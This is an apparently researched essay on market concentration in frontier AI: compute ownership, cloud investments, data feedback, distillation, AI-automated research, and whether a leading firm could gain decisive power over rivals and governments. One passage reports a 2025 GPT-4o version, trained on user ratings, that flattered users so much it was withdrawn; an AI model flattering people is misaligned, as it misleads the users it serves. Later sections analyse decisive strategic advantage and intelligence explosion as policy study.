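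These companies have also promised to spend much more in the years ahead. FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that found about $3 trillion of such commitments at nine companies, mostly for AI. That was roughly three times what they owed on their existing leases and long-term loans. Some of the commitments are rent for data centres not yet in use. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) reports that five companies had agreed to about $1.09 trillion of future lease payments by August.

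Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) explains that suppliers and data-centre developers borrow against the promise of future payments. A company with a good credit rating can therefore get others to build before it has paid anything. A start-up with a weaker rating can't easily do the same, so it either pays more for capacity or waits longer. Axios also notes that outsiders don't know over how many years the companies will spend the $3 trillion, so the figure is hard to compare with a year's capital spending.

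A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its newsletter gave slightly lower figures for both dates, so the exact share is uncertain, but it rose in both sets of figures. Google held the most, mainly because of the chips it designs itself.

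OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably used less than half. A newcomer with enough money could in principle have rented some of the compute that these developers weren't using. Epoch AI expected the leading developers' share to grow in 2026, because their revenue and funding let them add compute faster than the rest of the world.

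### How cloud companies are tied to AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for compute, and those companies also own parts of them. In a typical deal, a cloud company invests in a developer, which agrees to spend some of the money on the investor's servers. If the investment is $10 billion and the developer must spend $6 billion of it on that company's cloud, the investor gets most of its cash back as revenue, though it still has to pay for the servers. The investor also keeps a stake in a possible competitor, and the developer gets scarce chips without having to find the cash first.

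Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024 and was originally its only cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra thought this gave Microsoft considerable power over OpenAI, especially as Microsoft was developing its own models. In 2025, however, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position, and OpenAI signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A developer that can move its work between several cloud providers is much harder for any one of them to control.

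Critics think the ties weaken competition even so. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that exchanging cloud capacity for shares binds developers to "the very firms they might otherwise displace". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks the cloud companies are in the best position to win, because more demand for AI from anyone means more demand for servers. In October 2024, OpenAI asked its new investors, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals, but a year later Nvidia and Microsoft both announced investments in Anthropic.

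A cloud company that owns part of several developers has less reason to want any of them to fail, but also less reason to compete hard with them. The cloud companies hold most of the advantage in compute, which is the most important point for the question of dominance. Google is the exception among developers, because it builds a frontier model and also designs chips and owns data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to own far more of their compute to be in a similar position, and both have reportedly shown interest in doing so.

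### What a bust could do

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, has warned that three companies control two thirds of American cloud capacity (Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists*). In November he warned that a railroad-style collapse in AI investment would let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (Wheeler 2026, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*).

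America's railroads do show how that can happen. They borrowed heavily and built more track than the traffic could pay for, and many went bankrupt after the financial panic of 1893. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised them into larger systems. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's track.

An AI developer could get into the same trouble. It signs contracts for years of compute because it expects its revenue to keep growing. If investors lose confidence before it makes a profit, it still owes the money, and the most likely buyer for the company is a cloud provider that already supplies it and owns some of its shares. Even a strict merger authority might not stop such a takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology, without formally buying the company. Amazon made a similar arrangement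 with Adept, and Google did so with Character.ai.

The argument assumes that the largest companies would survive the bust better than their rivals. They probably would, because they have other profitable businesses, but they have also promised to spend the most. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reported about $900 billion of commitments at Alphabet alone, nine times as much as a year earlier. By then, Alphabet and Amazon were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

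A bust can also help newcomers. After the dot-com crash of 2000, young companies could hire engineers and buy used servers and network capacity cheaply, and Google grew during those years. Something similar could happen with AI data centres, but chips go out of date within a few years, whereas fibre-optic cable lasts for decades. Buyers would therefore have to act quickly, which again favours companies with cash.

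### What user data did for search engines

The data feedback loop is the other supposed source of a lasting lead. More users yield more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users. Researchers have measured this effect much more carefully in web search than in AI.

A search engine learns which result people prefer by counting clicks, and the margin of error of such a count is roughly 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of searches. Suppose a large engine gets 100 times as many searches for every phrase as a small one. For a popular phrase, the large engine might have a million searches and the small one 10,000. Their margins of error are then 0.1 and 1 percentage point, so each has enough data to identify the better result. For a rare phrase, the large engine might have 100 searches, which gives a margin of 10 points, while the small one has a single search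 and so almost no evidence of which result is better.

An experiment by Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues fits this pattern. They varied how much data a small search engine could use while keeping its algorithm fixed. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, apart from personalisation, and most of the difference in quality came from less popular searches. Schaefer and Sapi found in Yahoo's records that results improved as more people searched for the same phrase, and improved faster when Yahoo knew more about the individual users.

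Searches that are individually rare are common as a group. Judge Mehta's ruling against Google cited a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. A rival can't make up for the missing data with a better algorithm alone.

A large stock of old records may add little to a search engine, and seems to be worth much less than a steady flow of new and unusual searches. Chiou and Tucker (2017) found little evidence that search results got worse when search engines, after pressure from regulators, began keeping records of past searches for less time.

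Differences in quality don't fully explain Google's lead. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with Americans who searched on desktop computers. Making Google's users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards. Many had evidently underestimated Bing because they never used it. The researchers also estimated that sharing Google's search and click data with Microsoft would change market shares only slightly, which casts doubt on how much Mehta's data-sharing order can achieve by itself.

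### What user data do for AI models

Nobody has published comparable experiments for frontier models. Korinek and Vipra accept that the feedback loop exists but say user data are not the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if the value of extra data falls quickly enough as a firm collects more. A follower then gains more from its next million users than the leader does.

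A conversation is also harder to learn from than a search. Clicking on a link and not coming back is a fairly clear sign that the page was useful, but a chatbot user may like a wrong answer. In April 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Feedback works better where success is easy to see. The company behind the coding tool Cursor reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted was 28 percent higher. This is a data feedback loop, although it concerns one narrow feature and the figures come from the company that sells it.

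The developers' own record is better evidence. OpenAI has had by far the most consumers since 2022, but Anthropic, with about a fifth as many paying American consumers, has matched or passed it in capability. Google, Meta and xAI can all train on data from their own platforms, which include YouTube, Instagram and X, yet Meta and xAI were well behind the frontier in July 2026. Many users and large private stores of data have evidently not been enough to take the lead. However, Anthropic has many programmers among its customers, so the right kind of user data may still give a developer an advantage in one field.

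Developers can also make data. They can have a model write thousands of solutions to a programming problem, run each one and train on those that work. Korinek and Vipra describe this as replacing data with compute. A rival's ability to compete therefore depends less on how many users it has and more on how many chips it has.

Customers' own experience can also tie them to a developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users and gets better at doing so with practice. If that experience applies only to one model, the company would have to start again after switching, so it has a reason to stay. The developer finds it harder to keep a customer that can use its experience with other models. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that companies can partly control the strength of a developer's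 hold by building software that works with several models.

### Google's access to publishers' content

Google has one source of data that its rivals can't match by attracting users or buying chips. Website owners who want to appear in its search results have to let its crawler, the program that collects web pages, read their sites. They can block OpenAI's crawler without losing any visitors from Google, and Korinek and Vipra cite a survey in which 79 percent of American news sites did.

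Since 2023 publishers have been able to tell Google not to use their pages for AI. But according to Jing (2026), in *Google Isn’t Competing in AI on a Level Field*, evidence in the search case showed that Google applied this opt-out only to products from its DeepMind laboratory and still used the pages for the AI summaries in its search results. To keep its pages out of the summaries, a publisher would have had to leave Google Search. Britain's competition authority intervened in June 2026 to get publishers a fairer deal.

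Jing argues that Google is using its search monopoly to gain an advantage in AI, and encourages rival developers to sue. She cites an internal estimate that honoring every publisher's opt-out would have removed about 80 billion of 160 billion tokens, which she describes as roughly half of Google's training data. But the 160 billion tokens can hardly be all of that data, since Korinek and Vipra mention a Google model that had already used 1.87 trillion words by 2023, more than ten times as much. The estimate shows that many publishers had opted out of one dataset, but not that Google's models would be much worse without their content.

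Google's advantage probably matters more for answering questions about current events than for training. An AI assistant that can't read today's news answers such questions worse, however capable its model is. Rivals can pay publishers for access, and several have signed licences, but each has to negotiate for what Google gets through search.

### How followers keep up

Distillation is the cheapest way to catch up with a better model. A developer that is behind sends the leading model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It doesn't need to see the leading model's parameters, and it avoids much of the trial and error that the leader paid for.

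Early attempts to imitate large models by training small ones on their answers were disappointing. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small model called Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model, and a leaked Google memo cited such projects as proof that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from competitors. Vipra and Korinek cited later tests in which the imitators sounded like the larger models but lacked their range of knowledge and skill.

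The method has since become much more powerful, because the examples can include a model's step-by-step reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples from its own large R1 system. One that could run on a laptop beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in mathematics. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude without permission.

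A leader can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best model for itself. Keeping the model private stops distillation completely but gives up the revenue it would earn. A follower that relies on copying has to wait until there is a model to copy, so copying can shorten a leader's head start but not end it.

Ideas spread in other ways too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI was the first to turn it into a popular product. After ChatGPT appeared, Google and OpenAI became much more secretive, though many developers of open-weight models still publish their methods. People also take knowledge to new jobs, and California, where most American developers have their offices, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Former OpenAI employees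 founded Anthropic, for example. The same freedom lets the richest companies hire away a start-up's whole team, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and many customers use several developers at once, so a leader can't keep its business just by being first. Rich rivals are an equally important check. Amazon, the biggest spender of the four large technology companies, accounts for only about 30 percent of their combined capital spending. Any of the four could pay for a frontier model, whereas the start-ups that took on Google in search never had that kind of money. But Meta's results show that money alone doesn't get a company to the frontier.

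### Four possible markets

Some writers expect imitation to outweigh the advantages of compute and data. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a market like the electricity grid, with several providers, prices close to cost, and most of the value going to users. But electricity is an awkward example of competition, because local networks are usually monopolies and prices stay close to cost through government regulation. Vipra and Korinek suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI developers might need similar regulation, like that of public utilities.

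Gahntz leaves the outcome open and describes four scenarios, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers of applications and companies that control distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
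| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Companies with data and expertise in a particular field |
| Big AI | No | High | The few developers that can afford the next model |

The illustrative imitator with average costs of $80 belongs to the Generic AI scenario. If developers had to spend billions even to match last year's model, the same market would become Brent Crude AI, named after oil, which is much the same whoever sells it but takes an enormous company to extract. In the Big AI scenario, imitations never get close enough to the newest model for customers to stop paying extra for it.

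In 2026 the market for AI in everyday work is moving towards the Generic AI scenario, with many sellers and falling prices. The market for the best models is closer to the Big AI scenario, although the three leading developers are too evenly matched for any one of them to charge what it likes. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the leading developers' valuations, so investors are in effect betting that compute and data will protect these firms from competition.

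Companies that supply chips and computing capacity do well in all four scenarios. A challenger could therefore replace today's leading developer, as Google replaced AltaVista, and still pay the same few companies for its servers.

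## Could AI that does AI research turn a small lead into a lasting one?

The leading AI developers are only weeks or months apart, and in an ordinary market a lead that short does little harm. A short lead would matter more if the leader's models sped up its research, because each month of lead would then represent more progress. But if the follower's research sped up as well, the follower would need less time to close the same gap.

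### How a few months could be decisive

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, challenged the view that only a sudden jump in capability could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and many projects take part. His argument had four steps:

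1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered the world.
2. When progress speeds up, the lead needed for this shrinks in proportion. At 10 to 100 times the speed, it is between 3 years and 0.3 years (just under four months).
3. Leads of that length are fairly common, and one could well arise in AI.
4. The leading project has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years if it keeps its discoveries to itself.

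He put the chance that a soft takeoff would give one project such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

The best support for the first step comes from naval history. Iron-hulled steamships made the finest fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. But weapons depend on the industry behind them. Kokotajlo suggested that Germany in 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910, and a reader replied that its tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. This problem would be worse for a company than for a country, since a company usually leads in one technology and buys everything else.

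Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but spies and entrepreneurs took the designs abroad. Kokotajlo thought one company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. He also doubted that spying would become 10 to 100 times more effective just because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb.

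### Christiano's objection about trade

Paul Christiano doubted that a company could get far ahead by hoarding its discoveries. Companies often benefit from one another's secrets by buying products they do not know how to make. A company that sold nothing would have less money for other companies' products, including the chips it needs, and would fall behind rivals that sold their inventions and reinvested the income. AI laboratories could live on investors' money in 2019, but Christiano thought this was because their products were not yet worth much.

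Christiano also thought that AI progress depended more on compute, energy, data and other software than on a few brilliant people sharing ideas. A project with more compute than all its rivals together would already account for a large share of the world's spending. He would think of a project that size as a coalition of states.

Kokotajlo replied that investors, a rich parent company or a government could pay for a secretive project for several years, which might be long enough. A government could tax the whole AI industry to fund it. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of other countries and win a war easily, so their disagreement narrowed to whether a company could do the same.

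Developers have since found a way around part of this problem. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic get a model's answers but not its parameters, so a developer can sell access and keep its methods secret. It can also sell one model while using a better, unreleased one for research. Christiano's point about inputs holds up better, because OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of their compute.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

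Kokotajlo later withdrew the fourth step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has that the follower lacks and the clock-time lead, which is how many months or years behind the follower is.

Suppose the leader has 30 private ideas. If the follower discovers 10 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the follower discovers 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas leave it only 0.3 years behind. The leader would need 300 private ideas to stay three years ahead.

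Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. The same happens if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If most progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance between them grows only slightly and the time between them shrinks a lot.

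In his simple model, a project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. Let *s* be the share of the leader's progress that comes from its own secret work, and assume that this share stays the same. Public discoveries help both projects equally, so the gap in ideas grows only through secret work. By the time the general pace has risen by a factor of *M*:

lead in ideas = original lead × *M*ˢ

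clock-time lead ≈ original lead × *M*ˢ⁻¹

For a leader that starts with 30 private ideas and a three-year lead, a tenfold rise in pace gives these results:

| Share of the leader's progress from its own secret work | Lead in ideas | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | Under 4 months |
| 10% | 38 | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 95 | 11 months |
| 90% | 238 | 2.4 years |
| 100% | 300 | 3 years |

In the first step of Kokotajlo's argument, a decisive lead was 30 years of progress at the old pace, or 300 ideas in this example. Only a leader that makes all its progress itself gets 300 ideas ahead. A leader that makes half its progress itself triples its lead in ideas, but still has less than a third of the lead it needs.

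Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. If its rivals published everything, a 30 percent share would give it only 60 ideas and a seven-month lead in the example. If they were secretive too and published just 20 of every 70 discoveries, the company's own 30 would make up 60 percent of the ideas it could use, and its lead would grow to about 119 ideas. That is still well short of 300, so Kokotajlo's estimate requires a larger lead at the start or a much greater acceleration.

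AI companies have published less since 2022, which raises the share of their research that is secret. Distillation, staff moves and open-weight models lower that share. Nobody has measured it, though the length of a company's lead in calendar time depends heavily on it.

### RAND's model of two blocs

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) asked how a lead could last even if knowledge spreads. His model for RAND compares a leading bloc with a following one, each a country or group of countries, after AI becomes able to replace human workers in every task. It tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (*T*), how widely they deploy it (*D*), and how much hardware they have to run it (*H*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal and 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's.

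The leader first gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, technology and deployment change as follows:

d*T*/d*t* = *λ₁T* + *βD*

d*D*/d*t* = *ρT* + *λ₂D*

If *λ₁* and *λ₂* are negative, they are decay rates that show how fast each gap would close by itself as the follower learns. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years. The number *β* measures how strongly wider use of AI improves the technology through learning-by-doing, and *ρ* measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

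Even if both gaps tend to close by themselves, they can keep each other open. The gaps grow without limit if:

*βρ* > *λ₁λ₂*

Sytsma's "development flywheel" example shows why. Both decay rates are −0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which can in turn sustain a technology gap of 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. Each gap can sustain a larger gap in the other, so both grow.

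Hardware can stop this process, because a bloc cannot run more AI than its data centres can handle. When hardware is the limit, the leader can pull away only by using its higher income to build more. Let *λ₃* be the decay rate of the hardware gap and *μ* the strength of this reinvestment. If other investment also adjusts quickly, the gaps then grow if:

*βμ* > *λ₁*(*λ₃* + *μ*)

The table applies both tests to the values in Sytsma's own examples.

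| Example | *βρ* and *λ₁λ₂* | *βμ* and *λ₁*(*λ₃* + *μ*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | The gaps close |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | The gaps persist but stay limited |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | The gaps keep growing |
| Intelligence explosion | *λ₁* is positive | *λ₁* is positive | The gaps keep growing |

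With limited hardware, the "stable gap" example does not diverge, as it would if hardware were plentiful, but its values imply that the gap would take around 30 years to halve. For a follower, a lead that lasts for decades would be little different from a permanent one.

Learning-by-doing is a form of the data feedback loop, and there is little evidence that this loop is strong in AI. Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has good estimates of *β* or *ρ* for this kind of AI, so he tried every value from 0 to 1.

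### Four thousand simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In about 21 percent of the runs, the two blocs converged. In another 28 percent, they were diverging, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. In the remaining 2,024 runs, about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

Of those 2,024 runs, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive *λ₁*. A positive value means the technology gap widens by itself, because better AI helps the leader make still better AI. Reinvestment in hardware produced another 80 of the hundredfold gaps, and the development flywheel produced two.

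These shares depend heavily on the values Sytsma chose to sample. He drew *λ₁* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5 percent of draws, or about 2,500 runs. Roughly 78 percent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 percent of the rest. With all else unchanged, about 13 percent of all runs would have ended that way if *λ₁* had been positive in only 10 percent of draws, and about 70 percent if it had been positive in 90 percent. The simulations therefore show what happens if technology is self-reinforcing, but not how likely that is. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's short online summary of his report, also warns that the results are not calibrated forecasts.

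The upper limit of 0.50 comes from 2025 estimates by the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They put recent progress in AI software at a doubling of effective compute about every six months, meaning that the same chips could achieve twice as much. In logarithms this is about 1.4 a year. They thought that fully automating AI research could plausibly make software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma chose a factor of four, assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would remain with the leader after imitation:

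0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

If the leader kept only a twentieth of the speed-up, the result would be about 0.1. Kokotajlo's correction depends on much the same unknown, which is how much progress a leader can keep to itself.

The two models are also compatible in another way. Suppose the follower is always one year behind. If technology doubles in quality every year, the leader's is twice as good. If it doubles every two months, the leader's is 64 times as good. So as progress speeds up, a follower may stay one year behind while falling further behind in capability. The capability gap would narrow once progress slowed, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop the follower from catching up.

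Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong attempt to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap 93 percent of the time in runs without self-reinforcing technology, but only 12 percent of the time in runs with it. Acting earlier was more effective, but still prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the self-reinforcing runs.

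The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. In a few runs, the gap took only three years to appear. Governments and other countries might do a great deal in that time, but the model leaves out alliances and most political responses.

Sytsma's model concerns blocs, so its results are better evidence about the United States and China than about OpenAI and Anthropic. A company would find it harder to pull away from its rivals than a bloc would. Two developers in California hire from the same engineers, rent servers from the same companies and can study each other's products, so gaps between them should close faster. A company also can't direct a country's savings into its own data centres. But it may keep secrets better than a country, as Kokotajlo argued.

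### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI already does a large and growing share of the work at the companies that build it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) collects the evidence. Its authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Eth and Davidson. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

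OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

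These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 percent of a project's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 80 percent, it would finish five times as fast. Writing code is only part of research, so the 80 percent figure for code does not imply that research goes five times as fast.

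OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest. People still set its research priorities, and agents do very little of the high-level planning. Someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Part of the rise in experiments came from having more compute. These are the company's own figures, and it has a commercial interest in appearing close to automated research.

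Public data show some sign that AI capability is improving faster. The best capability score recorded by Epoch AI rose from about 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, roughly twice the usual pace. But the scores are uncertain, five months is a short time, and more compute may explain part of the increase.

### When would the process sustain itself?

Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so AI must improve its own research ability fast enough to compensate. Economists describe this balance with a number called the returns to research effort, *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress slows down if *r* is below 1 and speeds up if *r* is above 1, because AI's growing research ability then outweighs the growing difficulty.

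Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Based on the average of the underlying figures, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

AI software would by then be improving at more than ten times its present speed, and gains that now take a year would need only about five weeks. A firm three months behind would then have missed as much progress as a firm two and a half years behind today.

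The estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the plausible range for *r* extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding compute quickly, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. If so, they are too high for a period in which compute grows slowly. But they could be too low, because most leave out improvements developers make to a model after its main training.

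Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet sped up research enough to start an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also think companies may fully automate AI research within the next few years.

### The compute bottleneck

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. A company with a million AI systems doing research but no more chips than before might have to leave most of their ideas untested. How much this slows the company depends on how easily better thinking can replace experiments.

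Suppose research uses labour and compute in equal measure, and labour, in the form of AI researchers, increases 100-fold while compute stays the same. If one can fully replace the other, research output increases about 50-fold. If they are much harder to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (where 1 is the boundary between inputs that replace each other easily and inputs that don't), output nearly doubles, and adding more AI researchers can't raise it past double.

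Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour can replace compute fairly easily, so an intelligence explosion remains possible. In the other, researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best current AI models, and labour is a poor substitute for compute. Which model is right depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large AI models. Researchers can already make some of these predictions, but developers have published too little data to settle the question.

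*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability lets AI do tasks that only people could do before. If research needs every kind of task, a million efficient AI researchers could still have to wait for a few people to choose the next experiment. Acceleration therefore depends on gains in capability as well as efficiency.

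A compute bottleneck would slow everyone down but would not necessarily make the race more equal, because it would favour the developers with the most chips over those with the best ideas. Google might then benefit more from automated research than a smaller company with a slightly better model. This resembles the hardware route in Sytsma's simulations, which was slower and easier for the follower to interrupt.

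### Anthropic's two-week wait

Some developers now want to limit the use of new models in research. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that companies should slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models' capabilities. He called this an experiment and proposed that all AI companies wait 60 to 90 days.

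*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

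The 14-day wait has a much smaller effect, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. They attribute this to the AI model already in use being only slightly worse than the new one. OpenAI saw something similar in August, when new security rules cut the compute available to its Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. Its researchers gave more compute to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the reduction.

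In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

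How waiting affects the leader's advantage depends on who waits. If only Anthropic waits, its rivals gain up to two weeks with each new model. That is a small loss now, but if research became ten times faster, two weeks would bring nearly five months of progress at today's pace. If every developer waited equally long, their order would stay much the same, but a lead would grow more slowly because each generation of AI would take longer to contribute to the next.

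## Would a firm that won the AI market hold decisive power?

A developer that pulled far enough ahead might take nearly the whole market for AI models, as Google did in search. That alone would not give it decisive power, because a government might still be able to restrain it, even if it had the world's best AI and no serious competitors.

### How governments controlled earlier monopolies

Governments have overruled powerful companies quickly when they wanted to. In 1918, as a wartime measure, the US government took over the country's telephone network, most of which AT&T ran, and kept it for a year. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators the month before.

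Companies also depend on their employees, who can refuse to cooperate. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against the company's work on software for military drones, and Google let the contract lapse. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees were supporting their chief executive, but they could have used the same threat against him.

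The British East India Company is the best counterexample. It governed much of India and in 1803 had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. But it needed a charter from Parliament. In 1773 it also needed a government loan, and Parliament began to regulate it that year. In 1858, after a rebellion in India, the British government took over its territory. The company had something like decisive power over the people it ruled, but never over the British state. An AI developer might likewise come to dominate countries without an AI industry while still having to obey the American or Chinese government.

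An AI monopolist would have more leverage than most companies. Vipra and Korinek point out that a developer can refuse to serve a customer, which could ruin businesses that had built their products on its model. Because almost every industry can use the same model, they think developers may eventually compete "for the entire economy". A government that ran its services on the model would face the same threat. However, the government took over the telephone network in 1918 because it was essential too.

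Data centres are hard to hide, and they need a lot of electricity, which officials could cut off within hours. A large state also has far more money and force than even a rich company. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, while the US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year and commands the army.

### Christiano and Kokotajlo on companies and states

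In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano accepted that a major power might pull decisively ahead, but he doubted that a company could do so by hoarding its discoveries instead of trading. He thought a company whose technology made it far more productive than everyone else could take over just by selling its products. Kokotajlo was sceptical, because sooner or later governments would tax or nationalise such a company, or others would copy it.

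A reader pointed out that an AI project spending $1 billion a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double 17 times to match it. Most of any explanation of how such a project could gain decisive power would have to be about those doublings. Today's companies start much closer, since Alphabet's planned capital spending is about 1/600 of world output, which leaves just over nine doublings.

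Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to who can take over. His example was Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico, a region of several million people, with about 500 men in 1519 and ruled it about three years later. The example is a weaker precedent for a company seizing power than it looks, because Cortés had many thousands of local allies, smallpox killed much of the population, and the Spanish crown later took control of Mexico's government from him.

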